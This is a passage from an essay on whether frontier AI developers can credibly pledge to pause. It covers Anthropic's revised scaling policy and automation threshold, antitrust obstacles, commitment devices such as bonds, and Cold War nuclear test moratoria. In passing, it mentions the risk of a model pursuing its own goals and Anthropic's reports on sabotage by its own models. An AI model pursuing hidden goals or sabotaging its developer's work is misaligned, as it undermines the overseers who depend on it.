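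Under a lone pledge, a developer that finds a danger in its own model has to fall behind, which gives it a reason not to look too hard. Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids this problem, but it depends on what counts as a "similar" model, which they leave open. A rival that wanted to continue could argue that its model was different enough.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which Felstead has since compared for their risk under American antitrust law.

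| Version | What would make developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| Joint agreement | A commitment to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests all their models | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still present |
| Legal requirement | The law | Mostly removed |

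The voluntary version has the weakness Aumann identified. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that by default it would depend on goodwill. They suggest that companies could add ways for employees to report breaches, or give an outside body the right to inspect documents and interview staff. The shared auditor is more promising because the same organization would run the tests and tell everyone when to stop. But an auditor that tests finished models might not know about a developer's secret training run.

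### Anthropic's reciprocal pledge

In June 2026 Anthropic took a position that resembles the joint agreement. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, says the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if verification systems existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay adds that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

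Favaro and Clark admit that the necessary checks do not yet exist. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a complex technology, but note that such arrangements took decades to build. They promise that Anthropic will help develop the systems a pause would need.

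"We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will", and a small slowdown would satisfy the wording. A developer that planned to race could have published the same essay. Submitting to checks reveals more about a developer's intentions than calling for them, because checks remove the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that plans to cheat gets 5 from a joint pause that nobody can check, but 0 from one that everybody can. A developer that plans to keep its word prefers checks, because it gets 0 from a checked pause and could get −15 from an unchecked one.

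Anthropic's decision in September to admit embedded evaluators is therefore better evidence than the June essay. It is still limited, because a company might welcome evaluators while training normally and cooperate less once it has promised to stop.

### When a condition becomes an excuse

A company can promise almost anything if it expects the condition never to be met. The company in the earlier example gains 5 from a reputation for caution and loses 8 if it pauses. If a conditional pledge earns the same reputation, the company gains by making one whenever it thinks its chance of having to pause is below 62.5%.

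Requiring everyone to join can make that chance very small. If five rivals must all agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five do is only 33%. One reluctant company can then give the rest a reason to continue. Anthropic doesn't name the developers that would have to join, so it could later cite almost any holdout as a reason not to pause.

The political scientist Dave Karpf is suspicious of Amodei's September plan for related reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. This shows that Anthropic wanted to keep its commercial advantages, but a company can want that and still prefer a slower race.

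Karpf's objection to the evaluators is more serious. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators without that backing can only report a breach. A report may be enough to protect rivals, who can then resume their own training, but it does much less for the public, who would face the race that the pledge was supposed to prevent.

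A company that sincerely wants its condition for pausing to be met should be willing to spend money on meeting it and to say in advance what would satisfy it. By that standard, Anthropic's pledge is more than an excuse but leaves the company wide discretion. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". If building the checks takes longer than building the dangerous models, even a sincere developer that insists on full verification before it slows down will in practice race through the most dangerous period.

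### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that try to make a joint pause credible may also break the law. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker would want its rival to cut output even if it didn't intend to cut its own, so the offer fails the self-signaling test, as a pause pledge does. Antitrust law still discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin note that experiments generally support this caution. People who dismiss every unverified pledge as worthless have to explain why such talk sometimes helps firms collude. One possible explanation is that firms can often see their competitors' prices, but they can't see a training run.

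The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

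Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defense. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause aimed at preventing a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

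Pledges that rivals have reason to believe carry more legal risk. Commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and penalties all make a pause more credible, but they are also evidence that the companies made an agreement. A vague pledge that each company makes separately is legally safer but gives its rivals less reason to stop.

In September 2026 Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver. He wanted competitors to be able to discuss safety without the discussions themselves causing legal trouble, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The government would not have to take part. An American waiver would not resolve the antitrust question in Europe, where the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

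Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that wanted to divide the market or spend less on competing would ask for the same exemption. That is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but it doesn't show that safety talks are unnecessary.

Altman took a different position two days after endorsing Amodei's call. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, about the work of giving people confidence in OpenAI's safety, that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly.

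A company can do that alone, so it raises little antitrust risk. Altman's statement weakens the excuse that developers can do nothing until the law changes, but it doesn't show that they could lawfully agree on when to stop. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require a pause when models cross specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A more modest step would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into the rules for collaboration between competitors.

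### Developers who stay outside

An American law or waiver would not bring in Chinese developers. The LessWrong proposal for a phased slowdown argues that they might join because they are already behind and a delay of a week or two each quarter would do them little harm. It cites Hassabis's estimate that Chinese models trail Western ones by about six months.

That is probably too optimistic. If everyone accepts the same delay, the gap stays at six months, but a Chinese developer that stayed out while the leaders slowed down could narrow it. The small sacrifice of joining matters only if the developer also gets something from the agreement, such as a lower risk of disaster or access to chips.

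The leaders could still slow down a little without China's help. If an outsider is six months behind and keeps up its own pace, a delay of two weeks per quarter would use up the lead in just over three years, and a complete stop would do so in six months. The lead might last longer than that, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, which without China allows only a few years of gentle pacing or a short pause.

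## Can a developer bind itself?

An agreement to slow down, with or without China, works only if each company keeps its word even when it would gain from breaking it. Schelling's house buyer solved this problem with a bet he couldn't cancel. Similarly, a developer that wants rivals to rely on its pledge needs a rule it can't rewrite when the time comes to stop.

Anthropic is the best test case, because it published the first safety framework, in September 2023, and has logged changes to it since. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

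### Nine versions in three years

Under the first version, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company could loosen this rule only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic called the commitments its current best guess and said its board would have to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees appoint some of the company's directors.

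The October 2024 version kept the pledge but made it easier to avoid. Until then, tests chosen in advance were supposed to show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Now Anthropic had to argue that each model was far enough below that level, because it thought fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious about old ones. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the trigger now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", two of the company's founders. The new version also widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

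At the same time, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules during the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It judged the risk minimal in every case, and it deserves some credit for volunteering the list. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy. For example, it extended the limit between tests from three months to six.

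On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, it put the standard into force. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model, and that theft mattered less. This is reasonable, but an outsider would still have seen the company ease a requirement just before it had to meet it.

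Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which contained this change, still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The company removed that language in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, careless developers would set the pace. The first four versions of the policy had lasted 29 months in total, but the February version and four more appeared within five months, by July.

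Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that relied on the old text may get no warning.

### The commitments about competitors

The current policy replaces the pause pledge with three "commitments related to competitors". Two apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

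| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of the same kind | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
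| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic alone decides whether it has the evidence. It admits that it will often lack "enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies", and says it will then use its best judgment.

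Doubt about whether its rivals are far behind usually releases the company from its promise to delay. Suppose Anthropic treats 95% confidence as clear evidence, and thinks each of four rivals is 97% likely to be far behind. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four are far behind is only 89%, so the promise doesn't apply even though Anthropic is probably well ahead. Anthropic will have to delay less often if its rivals are more secretive.

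Neither promise to delay covers a race in which one competitor is both close behind and careless, which is the kind that most worries people who want a pause. Anthropic can reply that stopping would then give the careless company the lead, but the pledge still lapses when the danger is greatest.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead is easier to believe than the old pledge, because it limits what Anthropic can lose. If a rival catches up, the promise ends and Anthropic can resume development without having fallen behind. But the promise gives the rival no reason to slow down, since the rival can end the pause by catching up.

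### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has repeatedly changed what counts as dangerous automation of AI research.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No threshold for automated research, but one for a model able to copy itself and adapt without human help |
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development. Self-copying becomes a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing |
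| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| February 2026 | One level: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due to automation |

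On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model was not yet as capable as an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Fourteen days later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold. Anthropic had by then promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable new models, whether or not they reached the threshold, so it was already partly fulfilling the duty that the change removed. A rival would still have noticed that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models approached it.

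The July definition is more precise but hard to apply. In Anthropic's example, normal progress makes AI training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times as effective. A constant or slowing rate of progress doesn't meet the definition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to use this definition. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean 76 times instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it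 had not. Since two expert teams with the same data couldn't be sure, a competitor couldn't tell whether the threshold had been crossed.

In a share prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On November 9 it wrote that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, the company announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

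Both statements can be true, but Anthropic has crossed the tripwire without saying which model crossed it, and its promises to delay depend on having, or being about to have, a "highly capable" model. According to Zinner, the company is still "evaluating the implications". METR couldn't publish some of the forecasts it saw because Anthropic feared that the redacted material would help other developers.

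A company determined to avoid triggering its own threshold could have waited for firmer data, so the November announcement counts in Anthropic's favor. But crossing the threshold now has much milder consequences for the company. It plans to respond with security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, better testing and a published risk report, none of which requires a pause. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop. A developer that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold is likely to be more honest when less depends on the answer.

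### Was the pause ever promised?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Another critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

An employee who had publicly defended the old policy replied that it did state clearly when Anthropic would pause. He argued that whether the company might later change the text was a separate question. The critic answered that people haven't committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like.

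Karnofsky accepts some responsibility for the misunderstanding but rejects the charge of bad faith. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal when he helped design such policies in 2023. He hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards and give lawmakers something to build on. He was surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what, and which decisions had depended on those promises.

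The written record mostly supports Anthropic, since the policy always had an exception and the board could always revise it. Employees' reported statements support the critics, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting an impression that benefited it. For more than two years, Anthropic had a reputation for being willing to stop regardless of its rivals, although its policy allowed it to continue.

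The critic is right that, by Schelling's definition, the text alone was not a commitment, but the pledge could still have been one if breaking it would have hurt the developer enough.

### What did dropping the pledge cost?

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's other promises. By November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. It is hard to say how much of that criticism was about the pledge, because Anthropic had given safety advocates several other reasons to complain.

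Customers don't seem to have minded the broken pledge much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. He considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames unpopular models, a data retention problem and an impressive rival model from OpenAI. He doesn't list the pledge among the causes. In November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

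Employees were better able to punish the company, since some had reportedly joined because of the pledge. But anyone who resigned in protest would have given up a well-paid job, and perhaps some shares, in the months before the sale.

Anthropic's share price rose when it announced a new delay at the end of November. A single price movement proves little, and a delay of several weeks is short, but the rise suggests that investors won't necessarily punish a company for being careful. It also makes the delay a weaker signal.

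This evidence is an imperfect test of the penalty for breaking a pause pledge, because Anthropic dropped its promise openly, before it came due, and gave reasons. The penalty might have been far greater if an outsider had caught it secretly training a model that its policy told it to stop training. But a developer that can revise its promise will do that instead of breaking it, so rivals should expect the milder penalty.

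### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

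OpenAI's clause has a better trigger than Anthropic's because everyone can see when a rival releases a model. It slightly resembles the threat "if you race, so will we". But a threat that leaves something to chance has to make disaster more likely, and OpenAI promises that its response would not, so a careless competitor would have little to fear from it.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework as one of its models neared a threshold. It may have had good reasons, since people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. But the timing resembles Anthropic's in February, and competitors can reasonably expect any developer to reconsider its limits when it gets close to them.

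Google DeepMind reserved a similar freedom in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

If each company keeps its safeguards only while the others keep theirs, the arrangement can hold for years or collapse quickly. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

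### Why a developer might want to stay flexible

The revisions also show how easily a company can promise the wrong thing. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require them. If Anthropic had been unable to change the rule, it might have paused over a danger it no longer believed in. It also found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

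Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good by pushing many parts of Anthropic to work on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden help from a model. He doubts the company would otherwise have done as well at stopping people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. He is less sure the policy helped security, where it may have drawn attention to a few conspicuous measures and away from many small fixes.

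The next stage would have required protection against attacks by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or a similarly drastic restriction on the models. He thought either step would be unreasonable for one company acting alone. He added that staff who consider a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

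These are good reasons for a company to keep its safety plans flexible, but they don't make the plans more useful for influencing competitors, who need to know what the company will do when stopping is painful. A developer could keep most of its policy easy to revise and bind itself on a few points. For example, it might promise to publish any loosening six months before it takes effect. That would let it correct mistakes while giving rivals time to respond.

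### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Schelling's buyer was bound because his forfeit was larger than anything he could gain by exceeding his limit. A fine of a few million dollars is far less than a developer could gain by finishing a model first. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a court case might hurt a developer more than the fine.

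The California law also punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for changing it. A developer can weaken a promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. This prevents a company from quietly ignoring its own rules, but a rival could learn of a change up to a month late.

Anthropic has separated its legal obligations from its pledges. Williams and Freund note that it published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Its promises about competitors are in its voluntary policy. If a statute penalizes developers for breaking the promises in one document, they have a reason to put ambitious promises in another, or not to make them. However, California prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which may deter a company from falsely claiming to have paused.

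European law has larger penalties. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, which would be about $2 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

Securities law may already have affected Anthropic more than any of these. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The company disclosed it in the prospectus, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. That liability can force a company to disclose what it believes about its models, but it can't force the company to stop training them.

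A law that required the pause itself would bind a developer much more tightly. Amodei proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing. He calls Anthropic's recent measures first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Until Congress or the company formalizes them, Anthropic can withdraw them as it withdrew the pause.

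### Trustees, contracts and bonds

A company can also give someone else a veto. Anthropic has done this in one case. If the argument that other developers are creating risks anyway plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust can also demand an outside review. But the board only has to consult the trust before revising the policy, so it could remove the trust's veto without its consent.

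Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders, who hold a special class of share, can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust would take control only after enough founders had left. A formal power can also fail when used, as it did when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Trustees might find it easier to veto a weaker safety policy than to dismiss a popular chief executive, but only if the founders couldn't overrule the veto.

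A developer can sign a contract that gives an outsider the right to enforce its promise to pause. If the outsider is a competitor, the contract may break antitrust law. If it is a charity or a customer, a court might ask what the outsider lost when the developer failed to pause, and American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the loss. The outsider could also agree to cancel the contract for a fee, as the third person in Schelling's house sale could. The best partner would be an organization that wanted the pause for its own sake and had little use for the money.

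A bond avoids some of these problems. The developer hands a large sum to an independent body, which returns it if the developer keeps its pledge and gives it away otherwise. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $10 billion and a broken pledge would cost it $2 billion in lost goodwill. If outsiders are certain to discover a breach, a bond of more than $8 billion gives the developer a reason to pause.

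If they have an even chance of discovering it, the bond has to exceed $18 billion, because the developer would lose the bond and the goodwill only half the time. With a one in four chance, it has to exceed $38 billion. Anthropic could afford any of these bonds, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October. But Patell and Guest expect the temptation to grow as AI becomes more powerful, and Anthropic could not easily afford a bond that grew with it. If the pause would cost $100 billion by the time it came due, the bond would have to exceed $98 billion even if discovery were certain, which is about three-quarters of the money the company had.

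## What unverified pauses between rival states achieved

Several times during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both stopped testing weapons or gave some up, with little or no agreed inspection. No court could enforce a promise between them, and neither ever posted a bond. Some of this restraint lasted for years, but in one case apparent restraint concealed an enormous breach.

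### Arms control without a treaty

Schelling was writing about this kind of restraint during the first of these pauses. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants and in making the arms race cheaper and less risky. They counted unilateral steps and tacit understandings as arms control, along with negotiated agreements, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019).

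*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, describes when informal restraint can work. Its main example is the halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 without a signed agreement. Each side held back partly because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Schelling thought this required no trust, and he suspected that the two sides would understand each other better if they openly admitted their distrust.

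Rival states that pause without verification need a simple limit that both can recognize. Schelling expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a selective one. If each country chose which sizes of bomb to stop testing and at which altitudes, the two would probably choose different limits, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Each government also has to make clear what it is doing and what it wants in return, because no written agreement exists to settle later arguments.

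Schelling didn't think informal restraint always required inspection, but he warned that cheating matters more when both sides have few weapons. Suppose each country feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles as it does. If both have 1,000, a cheat has to build and hide another 1,000 to upset the balance, but if both have 10, it needs only 10 more.

In this account, if one country breaks the understanding, the other stops restraining itself too. The understanding is therefore closer to a pair of reciprocal pledges than to a threat that leaves something to chance.

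### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower complained about the timing in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) and accused the Soviet government of putting its promise in headlines and its conditions "in small type".

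American officials disagreed about who would gain from a halt. The Defense Department thought it would hurt the United States, while the president's science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union made the offer when it was behind.

Eisenhower went ahead with the planned tests, added some more, and agreed to stop on October 31. Both countries hurried to test before the pause. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the American deadline. Eisenhower overlooked the two November tests because he hoped the Soviets would stop, and they did, for nearly three years.

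Each side could easily detect a test in the atmosphere. Underground tests were harder to detect, because a small explosion looks like an earthquake on a seismograph. American scientists had thought they could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, or the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. In January 1959, new data raised that figure to about 20 kilotons, more than the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

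The Americans wanted many inspections on Soviet soil, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev eventually insisted on no more than three a year. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

In April 1961, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because getting caught would have done it too much political damage. But a month later, a White House official argued that the best military reason to resume testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. On the American side, Eisenhower had approved nuclear experiments that each yielded the equivalent of less than a pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

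By 1961, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was trying very hard to save their moratorium on nuclear tests. The American commitment had formally expired at the end of 1959, although the United States continued to abstain from testing. After a bitter meeting with Khrushchev in June 1961, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the negotiations while making the Soviets seem responsible. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on September 1, and the United States followed two weeks later.

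Both countries had been free to prepare for new tests during the moratorium. Soviet workers started digging test tunnels in the Arctic in 1960, according to NTI's *Underground Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya*. The first American tests after the moratorium were not very useful scientifically because the laboratories had prepared them at short notice. An AI developer that pauses training could likewise spend the time collecting data and chips, then restart faster than a rival that had taken the pause more seriously.

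Historians give different weight to the causes of the collapse. McDonnell thinks the difficulty of detecting cheating was arguably the most important. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, mention the quarrel over Berlin and note that the Soviet Union justified resuming tests by pointing to French tests, which had begun in 1960. France had never joined the moratorium, and a company that stayed out of an AI pause could give a developer the same kind of excuse.

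Kennedy tried again in June 1963 with a narrower pledge that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The new pledge covered only tests that the other side could readily detect, which suggests that the ability to detect violations mattered. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, so they may simply have wanted an agreement more than in 1961.

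### Gorbachev stops alone

The Soviet moratorium of 1985 is the closest of these cases to one developer pausing while its rival continues. In late July, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to all nuclear tests from August 6 until the end of the year, and said he would extend it if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but he extended the halt several times anyway.

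President Reagan saw the offer largely as propaganda. He told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would keep the United States from catching up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported that NATO specialists also suspected this and thought the Soviet Union had already done the tests it needed for two new missiles.

The United States was also developing a new generation of nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill (2026) point out in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that some American officials saw the moratorium as an attempt to hold back Reagan's planned missile defenses. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. A better-verified Soviet pause would probably not have changed his mind, since he wanted to test regardless of what the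 Soviets did.

A broken pause can evidently make the next one harder to believe for decades. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on the Soviet Union, recalled that many officials were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without verification. They remembered the end of the earlier moratorium in 1961 as a Soviet betrayal, although the United States had declared itself free to test nuclear weapons long before the Soviet Union did so.

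The way Gorbachev announced his decision didn't help. He wrote to Reagan privately on July 28 and told the world the next day, which Matlock called typical of the Soviet government when it did not expect agreement. The Americans behaved no better, rushing out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that they could present it as an answer to the Soviet "ploy".

Each side could monitor the other without much difficulty. Time magazine reported that seismic instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions there. A Soviet official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* counted 26 American tests during the moratorium, including four that the United States had not announced.

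Gorbachev also allowed private monitoring. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three American seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's history of the project. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign monitoring on their territory, so the offer was better evidence of good faith than another speech. It also bypassed the American government, which was not taking part.

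The host could still have this monitoring switched off. When the Soviet Union prepared to test again in February 1987, it told the Americans to turn off their equipment for at least three days, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to resume N-testing*. It had announced the test, so it was not hiding it. But monitoring is less useful if the host can stop it just when there is something to measure.

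The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests lasted about 19 months. In August 1986, an American government service that followed foreign broadcasts noted that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify it to his own people and might be under pressure to resume testing (FBIS, 1986). That December, senior Soviet officials proposed ending it after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed later that month.

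Gorbachev called his moratorium on nuclear tests a success. It failed to stop American tests, but it may have helped in other ways. Bidgood and Revill think it revived negotiations on testing, which led to a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. They also cite historians who believe that Gorbachev's persistence wore down Western distrust. This is plausible, but the moratorium's effect is hard to separate from that of his other actions, such as agreeing in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles.

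A similar Soviet pledge had more effect because it influenced Congress. The Soviet Union had promised in 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and Gorbachev continued its pause in testing them. The Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985. Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. Bunn and Holloway report that Congress kept some form of this restraint until 1995. Ruby's imaginary Anthropic pause also relied on lawmakers to respond when the rival would not.

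### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He intended to do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, but he listed the steps he hoped it would take. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the nuclear warheads of tactical missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from Soviet ships. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed these promises for Russia in January 1992.

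The two governments moved this fast because they skipped the usual negotiations over verification. Sokov and Potter note in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the pledges had no procedures for exchanging data or verifying what happened to the weapons. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a treaty that would have added verification, but the United States wasn't ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. Corin adds in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges were politically but not legally binding.

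Both sides had good reasons to give up these weapons anyway. After Soviet hardliners tried to seize power that August, Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. Bidgood and Revill note that both countries had largely finished modernizing their nuclear forces, so neither was giving up a program it badly wanted to complete.

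Bush's announcement still seems to have mattered. Many senior Soviet officials doubted that it was genuine, and Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser recalled that someone had to talk them into a positive response. This must have been easier because the American offer was already public and included large cuts that did not depend on a Soviet reply. The pledge helped two governments with roughly the same goal act at the same time, as in the stag hunt.

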